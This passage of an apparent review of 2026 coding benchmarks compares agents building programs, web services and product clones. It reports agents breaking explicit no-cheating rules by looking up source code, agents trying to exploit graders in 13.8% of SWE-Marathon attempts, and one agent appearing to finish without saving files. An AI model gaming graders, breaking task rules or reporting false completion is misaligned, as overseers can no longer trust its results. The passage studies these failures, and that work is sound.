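Changing the programming language is another way to test for copying. MirrorCode's leaderboard uses Go and Ada for most programs. Go is popular, while Ada has far less public code for models to learn from. A model that has memorised gotree's source could write it out in Go, but would have to translate it into Ada. Equal scores in the two languages would be strong evidence against word-for-word copying. A lower score in Ada would be harder to interpret, because models are also less practised at writing it. The headline score averages over both languages, which hides any difference between them.

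ProgramBench found mixed results when it required models to use a different language from the original program. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored noticeably lower, as we would expect if they had relied on memory. But all three GPT models improved, each by 4.2%, and the other four models changed little. The share of programs written in Python rose from 36% to 51%, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the restriction pushed some models towards a language they do better in. If so, the two Claude models may have scored lower because they could no longer use a language that suited them.

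The finished programs provide some further evidence that the models did not recite the original source code. Among those that passed at least 75% of ProgramBench's tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and most had only a few files. Recited code would have been closer to the original in size and layout. A model could still have remembered the algorithms, the output format or the wording of error messages, all of which help with exact reproduction. RepoZero requires models to write in a different language, but this does not rule out memorization either, since a model can translate what it remembers.

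An agent with internet access can look up a program's source code instead of remembering it. In a separate ProgramBench experiment, the researchers gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rules on 36% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. In most violations, the model looked up the source code. These rates are rough, because the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs for the three stronger models. But they are high enough to cast doubt on scores from benchmarks that allow internet access, as NL2Repo-Bench did in its first experiment.

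### Are the tests fair?

Because the agent can run the original program, it could in principle discover the expected output of every test. ProgramBench checked all 200 programs for tests that use undocumented commands or options, and found none. It also looked for output that depends on how a program is written, such as the rounding of decimal numbers. Five programs could plausibly produce such output, but none of their tests relied on it.

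The audit addresses whether an agent could find the right answer, but not how likely it is to try the input that would reveal it. The agent that wrote the tests had read the source code and chose inputs to reach the parts not yet covered. The agent being tested has only the program and its manual. For example, a documented option may behave differently for a file with 65,537 lines. Someone who has read the code will know to test this, while someone who hasn't would find it only by luck. A few such tests per program would be enough to keep the fully solved rate near zero.

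The generated tests can also be too lenient, because they don't run every line. In a sample of 100 programs, they ran an average of 79.7% of the lines, more than the 56.8% run by the projects' own tests. On twelve projects whose own tests check the whole program's behaviour, the generated tests covered slightly less than the developers' tests, and for the documentation tool doxygen they covered only 13%.

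A vendor has since audited the tests, and a version called ProgramBench Vetted is based on that audit. The vendor may have a commercial interest in the outcome, so the audit would be more credible if independent researchers repeated it. Scores on ProgramBench Vetted belong in a separate list from scores on the original.

### How often is there a working original?

Some real projects resemble these tasks. A company may want to move an old system to a modern language, or replace a tool whose source code it has lost or has no licence to reuse. Programmers who write a new compiler for an established language can compare its behaviour with that of an existing one. In most migrations, though, the team also has the old source code, which makes the work easier than in MirrorCode. The benchmarks don't show how often real projects resemble their tasks.

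Most new software has no original to consult. ProgramBench compares running the program to asking a product manager, the person who decides what a product should do, how a feature should behave. In both cases, the developer has to work out which questions to ask. But a developer can run the program to answer thousands of questions and get immediate, exact and consistent results, while a product manager may be busy, may not have thought about the matter, or may change their mind the following week.

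Another objection, from a reader's comment on *The Epoch Brief*, is that many MirrorCode programs are collections of standard functions with little overall architecture, so a model can rebuild them one small piece at a time. The reader adds that the 56% comes mostly from the simplest programs. The results by program size are consistent with this, and the leaderboard partly addresses it by leaving out the small programs. The claim about architecture is plausible for a toolkit like gotree, whose 40 commands can be written largely one by one, although they have to share a way of reading and storing trees. It applies less well to interpreters, whose parts depend closely on each other.

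ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a solution could be far slower than the original without losing any points. The gotree result is strong evidence that a model can write and debug a program of that size when it can look up the correct behaviour at any time. It is much weaker evidence about projects where people are still deciding what the software should do.

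## Building web services and complete products

Most new software has no original program to copy, and its users care mainly about whether it works. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore have agents build live systems. Depending on the task, the agent builds either a web service, which answers requests from other programs over a network, or a complete product with pages that people click through. In both cases, it has to get storage, logins and error handling working together.

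### From a README to a running service

*RepoGenesis* (Peng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on microservices, small web services that each do one job and run independently. A microservice accepts requests at addresses called endpoints. A to-do service might have one endpoint for adding a task and another for listing all tasks. The agent receives a README that describes the service's purpose, each endpoint's inputs and outputs, the login rules, the errors to return and practical details such as the network port. It must write the code, configuration and list of dependencies from this description.

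The benchmark has 106 services, 60 in Python and 46 in Java. Peng and colleagues set 76 aside for training models and tested agents on the other 30 (22 in Python and 8 in Java). Six of the 30 come from GitHub. For the other 24, researchers wrote the requirements by hand and supervised Gemini 3 Pro as it wrote the tests. Three language models then scored the tests, and a researcher settled large disagreements. At first their scores hardly agreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Clearer marking criteria raised alpha to 0.69, which is moderate, so some faulty tests may remain.

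Peng and colleagues report three measures. API coverage is the share of the required endpoints that the code implements, and the deployment success rate is the share of services that start. The third, Pass@1, is probably the average share of tests passed. It can't be the share of attempts that fully succeed, because five runs on 22 Python services make 110 attempts, so one complete success would give a score of 0.91%, and the paper lists nonzero scores below that, 0.15% and 0.81%.

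These are the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first four systems are open-source agents and the last three are commercial coding tools.

| System | Python: endpoints | Python: starts | Python: Pass@1 | Java: endpoints | Java: starts | Java: Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | 36.0% | 16.5% | 2.0% | 10.5% | 28.5% | 0.9% |
| MetaGPT | 73.0% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 74.1% | 54.0% | 2.1% |
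| MS-Agent | 69.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 66.5% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen-Agent | 60.5% | 17.0% | 12.7% | 60.0% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Antigravity | 60.0% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 27.6% | 50.0% | 17.8% |
| Cursor | 73.9% | 68.2% | 22.2% | 69.0% | 75.0% | 20.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 69.6% | 95.5% | 23.7% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 21.5% |

In Python, the commercial tools scored between 19% and 24% and the open-source agents between 2% and 13%, although the paper lists the same model for all of them. Scores varied much less among three general-purpose scaffolds on NL2Repo-Bench. Scores also depended on the model. In Qwen-Agent, GPT-5.1 scored 10.9% in Python, while the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B scored 0.35%. Larger and more complex services lowered the scores as well. Qwen-Agent with GPT-5.1 fell from 25.0% on easy Python services to 4.9% on hard ones.

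Peng and colleagues published the paper in July 2026, but the models they tested date from 2025.

### Why a service that starts can still fail

About 95% of Copilot's Python services started, and they contained about 70% of the required endpoints, but they scored only 24% on the tests. An endpoint can exist and still return the wrong data or accept a request it should reject. For example, a to-do service might save new tasks in one place but read the task list from another. It would start and report that a task was saved, but the list would stay empty.

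Mismatches between files accounted for 50% of the 277 failures that Peng and colleagues classified, incoherent architecture for 26%, and dependencies for 24%. In Python, 63% of the failures came from mismatches between files, while in Java 45% came from dependencies.

MetaGPT wrote a larger share of the Python endpoints than Copilot did (73%), but fewer of its services started (only 13%). Some agents left out the script that launches the service or wrote it incorrectly. Others used outdated syntax for Javalin, a Java web framework, and their programs crashed when run. Cursor with the older model GPT-4.1 sometimes appeared to finish successfully without saving any files.

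Antigravity's Python services scored 19.2% on the tests in the table, even though only 13.6% of them started. This doesn't fit the definitions, because a service must be running to pass a test. Peng and colleagues may have started the services differently for the two measures. That probably doesn't account for the large gap between startup rates and test scores for Copilot and Cursor, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

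The requirements were also unusually good. Peng and colleagues point out that real requirements are often ambiguous, incomplete, or provided a little at a time.

### Grading a product by using it

Some benchmarks grade a finished product with a browser agent, which clicks through its pages as a user would. The agent works from screenshots and follows a test plan in ordinary language, such as "create an account, add a task, reload the page and check that the task is still there".

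*Vibe Code Bench* (2026) grades web applications this way. It has 100 application descriptions and 964 test workflows, with 10,131 steps in total. The best model at the time scored 61.8%. The paper reports that agreement between graders ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%, so the choice of grader can change a score a great deal.

Vals AI, the company that runs the benchmark, also tried having models write unit tests and browser scripts for each application. It chose the browser agent alone because the agent could test the applications thoroughly and its verdicts agreed well with those of human testers. A workflow passes if more than 90% of its steps pass. Workflows average 10.5 steps, and those with at least 11 can pass with one failed step. This stops a single grading mistake from failing a longer workflow, but it can also hide a real fault.

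### Cloning well-known products

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each. Agents had 2 to 10 hours. In five of the tasks, the agent has to build a clone of a product: a spreadsheet like Excel, a social network like Mastodon, a chat system like Slack, a payments service like Stripe or a storage service like Amazon's S3.

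For the Slack clone, the agent has to build a chat system that runs on several machines and also works with IRC, an older chat protocol. The graders run 129 tests of its API (the set of requests it accepts), 11 tests of the IRC connection and 3 tests of recovery from crashes, and a browser agent then uses the interface. The final score is the lower of the automatic test score and the browser agent's score, so a chat system that passes every API test still fails if its interface is unusable. Three of the other clones use the same rule, but the payments service has no browser grader.

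Each of the 13 combinations of agent and model succeeded in less than 30% of its attempts in June 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and each combination tried every task five times, for 1,300 attempts. Agents often failed because they checked their work poorly, declared the task infeasible or stopped too early. In 13.8% of attempts they tried to exploit the test environment or the grader, so Desai and colleagues audited every run and distinguished attempts at cheating from cheating that earned a pass.

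The 30% ceiling covers all 20 tasks, including machine learning and rewrites of existing libraries, so it doesn't measure how well agents clone products. In August, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) examined product cloning separately in *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, for which they wrote 12 new tasks based on business software such as Calendly, Shopify, Notion and Figma. They work at Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models.

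Each specification names the product and describes its API in detail, but leaves the architecture to the agent. Between 39 and 187 API tests make up half of the score, and a browser agent's verdicts the other half. Before accepting a task, experts built a reference version, which had to score 100% in each of three gradings. This check removes tests that a correct product would fail. It is less informative about whether the browser agent would pass a faulty product, or fail a correct one whose pages look different from the reference.

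Eight models built every product three times. The scores are average pass rates:

| Model | Overall | API tests | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 70% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42% | 43% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 40% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28% | 39% | 17% |
| GLM-5.2 | 27% | 33% | 20% |

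Seven of the eight models scored lower on the browser agent's checks than on the API tests. GPT-5.5's clones of HubSpot, a tool for managing customers and sales, passed about 85% of the API tests but 14% of the browser checks, because many working features couldn't be reached through the interface. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to have the opposite problem, with some pages appearing to complete an action when the API tests showed that the stored data was wrong or hadn't changed. Each method caught some faults that the other would have missed.

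### Double bookings and oversold stock

Agents were much better at the parts that most business software shares than at the rules that make a particular product useful. Across all the models, the builds passed 79% of login tests, but 50% of tests for concurrency (handling several requests at once) and 43% of those involving time.

When two customers try to buy a shop's last item at once, the program has to reserve it for one of them before it answers the other. In 22 of the 24 Shopify clones, both orders went through. The same kind of fault let two people book the same appointment in 16 of the 24 Calendly clones. Eighteen of the Calendly clones also offered appointments during the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward for daylight saving time.

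Other builds accepted requests they should have refused. Of the 24 Notion clones, 23 accepted malformed dates or invalid options, and 18 of the 24 Figma clones let one account open another account's private workspace.

Chauhan and colleagues don't give a fully solved rate, but based on these counts, at most two of the 24 Shopify clones and one of the 24 Notion clones could have been fully correct. An average of 74% would therefore mislead a customer about how close such a shop is to opening.

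Their comparison between basic features and each product's central feature is less reliable. For every product, they compare the group of tests where models did best with the group where models did worst, which would produce a gap even if the groups differed only by chance. For the Zapier, HubSpot and Notion clones, the central-feature figures (0%, 0% and 2%) are also identical to the interface-test figures in another chart, so they may describe the interface rather than the central feature. The counts of double bookings and oversold items don't have this problem.

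### Products that grow through requests

Customers rarely provide a complete specification at the start. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from Replit that more closely matches how many products develop. Replit's platform lets people build software by making requests to an agent, and the company uses the benchmark to choose the platform's models.

The benchmark, published in November 2026, has 17 web products modelled on widely used software. The agent builds them feature by feature in response to 241 requests, about 14 per product. A to-do product might start as a simple list and then gain due dates, shared lists and email reminders. The agent adds each feature to its earlier code, so it can break features that used to work.

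Grading happens only after the last request. A browser agent runs 544 test plans, an average of 32 per product, and a build succeeds only if it passes every plan for that product. The three strongest of the nine models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every plan for their product. No open-weight model produced a fully working product.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to 69 tasks with 5 to 15 dependent steps each, and its best model solved only 18.5% of them. But it requires full credit at every step, while an agent on ViBench 2.0 can fix an early mistake before grading.

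### How 98% of plans becomes 65% of products

The two ViBench figures are less contradictory than they look. If a build has 32 plans and an independent 98% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing them all is 0.98³², or about 52%. The same calculation gives very different results for other pass rates:

| Chance of passing each plan | Chance of passing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
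| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 85% |

The reported maximum of 65% of builds with no failures is higher than the 52% expected if failures were independent, which suggests that failures cluster in certain builds. At a 98% pass rate, a build fails 0.64 plans on average. If the other 35% of builds contain all the failures, they fail about 1.8 plans each, compared with about 1.3 if failures were independent and 48% of builds had at least one.

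Failures could cluster because one fault breaks several plans. If the login page doesn't work, every plan that requires an account will fail, so a build with five failed plans may need only one repair. Failures could also cluster because some products are harder to build than others. A customer's chance of getting a working product would then depend heavily on what they asked for, and 65% would underestimate it for some requests and overestimate it for others.

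The evidence for clustering is not strong. The 98% and the 65% may belong to different models. A pass rate reported as 98% could also be anywhere between 97.5% and 98.5%, which would put the predicted share of flawless builds between 44% and 62%. The prediction would also be higher if products had different numbers of plans. If half had 12 plans and half had 52, it would be 57% instead of 52%.

The table also helps to interpret the result for open-weight models. A model that passed 85% of the plans would produce a flawless build only about once in 180 attempts, so a model could score zero and still get most features right. Its builds might be useful to someone who can repair the last few faults, but someone who wants a finished product without reading code would still be left with one that doesn't fully work.

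### Mistakes by the grader

Errors by the browser agent multiply in the same way. If it wrongly failed 1% of the plans that a build should pass, more than a quarter of perfect builds would count as failures. To keep that share to about 3%, the agent could wrongly fail only one plan in a thousand. Catasta reports validating the grading protocol to keep the strict score reliable, and the 65% depends on how well that worked. If the agent passed builds with real faults, the score would rise.

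Even a perfect browser agent checks only what its plans cover. An agent shopping alone won't discover that two customers can buy the same last item, a fault that the SWE-Marathon-Ext results show is common. Passing all of ViBench's plans shows that the planned actions work in a browser, but other tests are needed to establish whether the build can handle many users at once or keep their data private.

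### Three releases, and what a working product costs

On ViBench 2.0, the share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% across three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Both scores cover only the eight products Replit has made public, so the 53% isn't directly comparable with the maximum of 65%. Each product must also have been built several times, because with one build per product the lowest score above zero would be 12.5%.

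The strict scoring may make the improvement look more sudden than it was. If failures were independent and the public products also average 32 plans, a rise from 90% to 98% of plans passed would raise the share of flawless builds from 3% to 52%. That share matters more to a customer, who would have needed about 33 attempts on average to get a working product with the first release and about two with the third. Since each attempt also cost less than half as much, the expected cost of a working product fell roughly 35-fold or more. This assumes that the customer can tell which build works, which would require thorough testing.

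*Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with the earlier ViBench, 24 applications cost an average of $10.47 each and took about 34 minutes, including grading. The agent received one requirements document per application, whereas a ViBench 2.0 product takes about 14 requests and may well cost more as a result.

The earlier version also drew more directly on what customers wanted. Replit developed it with Georgian, an investment firm that holds a stake in Replit. According to Georgian's *Vibe Check*, the team based the requirements on anonymised versions of applications that Replit's users had built. The products in ViBench 2.0 instead resemble famous software, as do the clones in both SWE-Marathon benchmarks. A model was probably trained on many descriptions of how such products behave, and can use them to fill gaps in a request.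 It would have less information about a small company's unusual way of scheduling deliveries.

Replit has a commercial interest in these results because they advertise what its platform can do. It also has a reason to measure accurately, since a misleading benchmark would lead it to pick the wrong models. Replit released the grader and eight of the products, so other researchers can check part of the work, but it kept the other nine products private. *Partial Routing* (2026) describes how Replit used the earlier ViBench alongside online A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users, before changing its own agent.

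## Frontier and open-weight models compared, and what training changes

No open-weight model produced a fully working product on ViBench 2.0. On NL2Repo-Bench, where a partly working library earns partial credit, open-weight models come much closer to closed ones. Researchers can also train open-weight models further and measure the effect, which helps explain where the differences come from.

### The scores published in November 2026

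These scores come from *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), by researchers at Beihang University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and IQuest Research. An NL2Repo-Bench score is the average test pass rate, and a SWE-bench Verified score is the share of tasks fully solved.

| Model | Weights | NL2Repo-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 75.3% | 96.0% |
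| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 56.8% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Open | 55.9% | 85.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 48.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 45.1% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 38.5% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 33.4% | 80.6% |

The top score on NL2Repo-Bench was 40.2% in December 2025 and rose by 35 points over about the next year. The best open-weight model in the table is Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026. It trails the best closed model by 19.4 points on NL2Repo-Bench and by 10.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

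The score gaps don't establish that open-weight models are further behind at building software than at fixing it. On SWE-bench Verified, the best closed model scores so close to 100% that its lead has little room to grow. If we count failures instead, Qwen3.8-Max fails 3.8 times as many SWE-bench Verified tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 1.8 times as many NL2Repo-Bench tests as Claude Opus 5.

The 19.4-point gap also mostly reflects Claude Opus 5's lead over every other model. GPT-5.6 Sol is 18.5 points behind it and less than a point ahead of Qwen3.8-Max. GLM-5.2 scores higher than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Closed models as a group had no clear advantage on RealBench either, though that test used older models.

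### Copied scores and different scaffolds

The researchers ran their own models in Claude Code, but they don't state whether they also ran the other models. At least some of the scores look copied. DeepSeek published a similar table in September, reproduced in AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF*. The two tables' scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on NL2Repo-Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, all match to the decimal. This would be very unlikely if each team had run the models itself.

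One copied score was already out of date. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) gives 38.5% as the score of a preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek's table lists the model at 61.5%. At 61.5%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would rank second in the November table instead of sixth.

Copied scores usually come from different scaffolds, which can change a result considerably. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 34.7% of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of changes to existing code, with the Terminus-2 scaffold and 55.0% with OpenAI's Codex. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored between 65.5% and 74.2% across eight scaffolds on DeepSWE, which also tests changes to existing code. Differences of a few points in the November table therefore mean little.

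The table's average column is even less reliable, because it skips missing scores. Kimi K2.6 has no NL2Repo-Bench score and averages 70.7% over the other four benchmarks. GLM-5.2 appears slightly worse because it averages 69.9% over all five, but it averages 75.1% on the same four.

### Newer open-weight models

DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September 2026 under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and run it (The Next Web, *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*). DeepSeek's table lists it with other recent models. Its ProgramBench column gives the share of programs for which a model passed at least 95% of the tests.

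| Model | Weights | NL2Repo-Bench | ProgramBench | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 75.3% | 37.0% | 74.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 64.0% | 20.3% | 74.2% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open | 61.5% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 58.0% | 17.5% | 67.5% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 58.0% | 19.0% | 66.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 56.8% | 23.0% | 73.0% | 34.4% |

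On these figures, the best open-weight model is 11.3 points behind Claude Opus 5 on NL2Repo-Bench, and four open-weight models are ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek tested its model in a scaffold it designed, which may have raised the model's score. The table leaves out the newest closed models, so the gap in December 2026 may be wider.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash matches Claude Opus 5 on DeepSWE but trails it on both benchmarks of from-scratch generation. The gap may depend more on how hard the tasks are than on a particular weakness in building whole programs. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also trails by 13 points on Terminal-Bench 3.0, which isn't about building repositories, but slightly beats Claude Opus 5 on the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1.

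DeepSeek updated the model's weights on 17 October. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, the update raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 31.2% to 42.3%, so a table of scores from September can be out of date.

The autumn 2026 report from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that leading open models reach similar scores two to five months after closed ones, at about a tenth of the cost in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). On NL2Repo-Bench, the delay depends on which closed model is used for comparison. In September, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was still below Claude Opus 4.8, which was available by June and has a score of 69.7% on NVIDIA's page, but it was already ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol.

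### Comparing models in the same scaffold

E2E-SWE provides a fairer comparison because Ding and colleagues ran every model four times on each task, in the same simple scaffold and without internet access. Claude Opus 5 fully solved 67.7% of the tasks, while the two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, fully solved 42.3% and 22.2%.

The gap between the best closed and best open-weight model is therefore 25.4 points, larger than in either of the other tables. Kimi K3 still did about as well as Claude Sonnet 5 (43.1%) and beat both Gemini Flash models. The experiment didn't include Qwen3.8-Max or any DeepSeek model, so the gap for open-weight models in general may be smaller.

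In the same team's rerun of NL2Repo-Bench, Kimi K3 had the third-highest fully solved rate, only 7.7 points behind Claude Opus 5. Ding and colleagues suspect that some of the benchmark's libraries are unsolvable, which would make the strongest models' lead look smaller than it is.

Memorised code could also explain the lead. To check for it, Ding and colleagues split each generated repository into overlapping sequences of 12 tokens and counted how many also appeared in the original code. More than half of the sequences matched in 25 of Claude Opus 5's 186 repositories, 30 of Claude Fable 5's, 4 of Kimi K3's, and none of GPT-5.6 Sol's or GLM-5.2's.

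Claude Opus 5's success rate was 9.6 percentage points higher on the 25 tasks with heavy overlap than on the rest. Those tasks make up 13% of the benchmark, so if recall caused all of that difference, it added about 1.3 points to the model's overall score. Claude Fable 5 did no better on its overlapping tasks than on its others, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no heavy overlap, led Kimi K3 by 19 points. Recall of exact code therefore explains little of the gap between frontier and open-weight models.

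Ding and colleagues used the strongest reasoning setting that ran reliably for each model, which was "xhigh" for Claude Opus 5, "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and "high" for both open-weight models. In separate tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scores rose with more reasoning up to the xhigh setting. Developers define these settings differently, so it is unclear how much the settings affected the gap.

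### How RepoFactory makes training tasks

Comparing finished models can't show why one does better, because the models differ in size, data and training method. The November paper is more informative because it is mainly an experiment in which researchers trained one open-weight model to generate code from scratch and tested it before and after.

Training required thousands of tasks that could be graded automatically. A system called RepoFactory supplied them by turning real Python projects into 10,159 training environments, each with a requirements document, an isolated workspace and tests. RepoFactory excludes repositories that appear in established coding benchmarks and keeps only those with at least five source files, fewer than 40,000 lines of code and a test suite that passes without internet access. An agent running Qwen3.8-Max then writes the requirements document, and a program checks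 that the document covers every name the tests import.

Many pipelines stop there, but RepoFactory revises each task for up to 12 more rounds in what the researchers call the Environment Evolution Loop. The agent can change the document, the tests and even the original code, so a finished task may differ from the project it came from. The loop tries to raise a score, Q = A × C × S:

- **A, validity,** is 1 if the original code passes all the tests and an empty workspace earns nothing. Otherwise it is 0, which makes Q zero.
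- **C, structural coupling,** measures how much the functions depend on each other. It equals R / N², where N is the number of functions and R is the number of ordered pairs in which the first function can reach the second by a chain of calls. Each function also counts as reaching itself.
- **S, implementation scope,** measures size. It equals log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + D) − 2, where D is the number of outside packages the project uses directly.

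A to-do program might have four functions, where `main` calls `add` and `list`, and `add` calls `save`. If each function counts as reaching itself, `main` can reach four functions, `add` can reach two, and `list` and `save` can reach one each. R is therefore 8, and C is 8/16, or 0.5. If no function called another, C would be 0.25.

A real library is much larger. Suppose it has 4,000 lines of code, nine outside packages, and 200 functions that can each reach six on average. C is 1,200/40,000, or 0.03. S is 3.60 + 1 − 2, or 2.60. If the task is valid, Q is 1 × 0.03 × 2.60, or about 0.078.

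Doubling the code to 8,000 lines, with C unchanged, would raise Q by 12%, while doubling the number of reachable pairs would double it. Going from nine packages to 19 would have the same effect as doubling the code, even if the extra packages added little work. Q takes little compute to calculate because no model has to attempt the task, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can learn from the task.

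There is some evidence that S tracks difficulty. With the tasks divided into five groups by S, Qwen3.8-Max fully solved 23.0% of those in the lowest group and 13.4% of those in the highest.

### What the training changed

Qwen3.8-Max attempted each task five times. The researchers removed attempts that scored 0.5 or less or failed quality checks, which left 10,947 attempts from 5,577 of the environments. They then trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, to imitate Qwen3.8-Max's actions in those attempts, and named the result RepoHorizen.

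| Benchmark | Before training | Trained without the loop | Trained with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8% | 41.3% | 46.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 70.9% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 42.4% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 59.7% | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 33.7% | 39.3% | 40.5% |

Training nearly doubled the model's score on NL2Repo-Bench without changing the model's size. The gap to its teacher, Qwen3.8-Max, shrank from 32.1 points to 9.5. All three model sizes tested improved, by 12.2 to 22.6 points.

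Comparisons with other developers' models are less certain. RepoHorizen reportedly surpasses GPT-5.5, but by only 1.3 points, and the scaffolds may have differed. The claim that it surpasses DeepSeek-V4-Pro holds only for the preview version.

The model's score rose with the number of training environments, reaching 36.5% with 3,000 and 46.4% with all 5,577, with no sign of levelling off. The researchers write that the gains become more pronounced beyond 3,000 environments, but those two scores don't support this, since the first 3,000 added 4.2 points per thousand and the rest added 3.8.

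Training without the loop still produced most of the improvement, 17.5 of the 22.6 points. The other 5.1 points could come from better tasks or from more of them. In a test on 500 repositories, allowing up to three repairs raised the number of valid tasks from 169 to 347. If the version without the loop also had fewer tasks, that would explain part of its lower score.

A smaller experiment held the quantity of training data fixed. The researchers revised 1,000 tasks to increase either S or C, and trained a new model on 2,000 attempts after every three rounds of revision. Between round 3 and round 12, the NL2Repo-Bench score rose from 30.2% to 32.9% with increased S and to 32.5% with increased C. The scores for C fluctuated between those rounds, so improvements this small could be partly due to chance.

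### Similar training, smaller gains

An earlier project, *DeNovoSWE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained the same model on a similar number of attempts, but the model improved much less. The project built 4,818 tasks from real repositories. Agents wrote a document for each capability of the original program, and other agents criticised and repaired the documents without changing the program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then generated about 11,000 attempts for training.

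With this data, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B rose from 23.5% to 27.1% on NL2Repo-Bench, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 22.6 points for RepoFactory. On BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo, a set of 50 tasks that also involve building a repository from its documentation, it rose from 43.8% to 50.0%. The starting scores on NL2Repo-Bench are almost the same in both studies, even though one used OpenHands and the other Claude Code, so they can't explain the difference in gains.

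The revision loop can't explain most of it either, because RepoFactory's version without the loop still gained 17.5 points. The teacher may matter more, since Qwen3.8-Max scores 55.9% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 38.5% for the preview version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Qwen3.8-Max also belongs to the same model family as the student, which might make its attempts easier to imitate. The studies also used different training settings and context lengths, so we can't tell from either one which of these differences mattered.

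Zhao and colleagues found that partly successful attempts are useful for training. Keeping only attempts that passed at least 95% of the tests gave a score of 25.0%, while a threshold that ranged from 90% for the easiest tasks to 60% for the hardest gave 27.1%. A strict threshold removes most of the hard projects, because even a strong model rarely completes them.

### General skill or practice at the format?

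RepoHorizen may have become better at programming in general, or it may have learned how to handle tasks in NL2Repo-Bench's format. Its scores rose on all four other benchmarks, which supports some general improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, it gained 6.4 points, eliminating 19% of its failures, compared with 30% on NL2Repo-Bench. It gained only 1.3 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers other programming languages, perhaps because all the training tasks were in Python.

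A comparison with Ornith-1.0-35B, another open-weight model of the same size, supports the narrower explanation. Ornith scores 12 points lower than RepoHorizen on NL2Repo-Bench but higher on the other four benchmarks, including by 22 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. If RepoHorizen's advantage came mainly from general skill, we would expect it to lead on other benchmarks too.

The tasks also closely resemble the benchmark's, with similar requirements documents and tests that come mainly from the original developers. The model could learn to copy every name exactly, set up the package so that imports work, and keep going until it has covered the whole document. Weaker agents in the first NL2Repo-Bench experiment often failed to do these things. These habits help when the user has a detailed specification, but less when the user has only a rough idea.

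Training on bug fixes did not produce the same gain. The researchers also trained the model on six open datasets of changes to existing code, with about 11,000 attempts each by the same teacher. The resulting models scored between 22.6% and 25.2% on NL2Repo-Bench, about the same as before training. Five of the six did worse than the original model on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the kind of task their data covered. The training method may have been a poor fit for those datasets, which would make RepoFactory look better by comparison.

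Training on bug fixes did help an older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised the model's score on NL2Repo-Bench from 4.3% to 18.3%, while training on whole repositories raised it to 23.0%. The older model may have lacked basic agent skills, such as running commands and reading errors, which either kind of training can teach and the newer model probably already had.

Neither team tested its model on from-scratch tasks in a clearly different format, such as rebuilding a program from its behaviour or building a web product through successive requests. A large gain on such tasks would be much stronger evidence of general skill.

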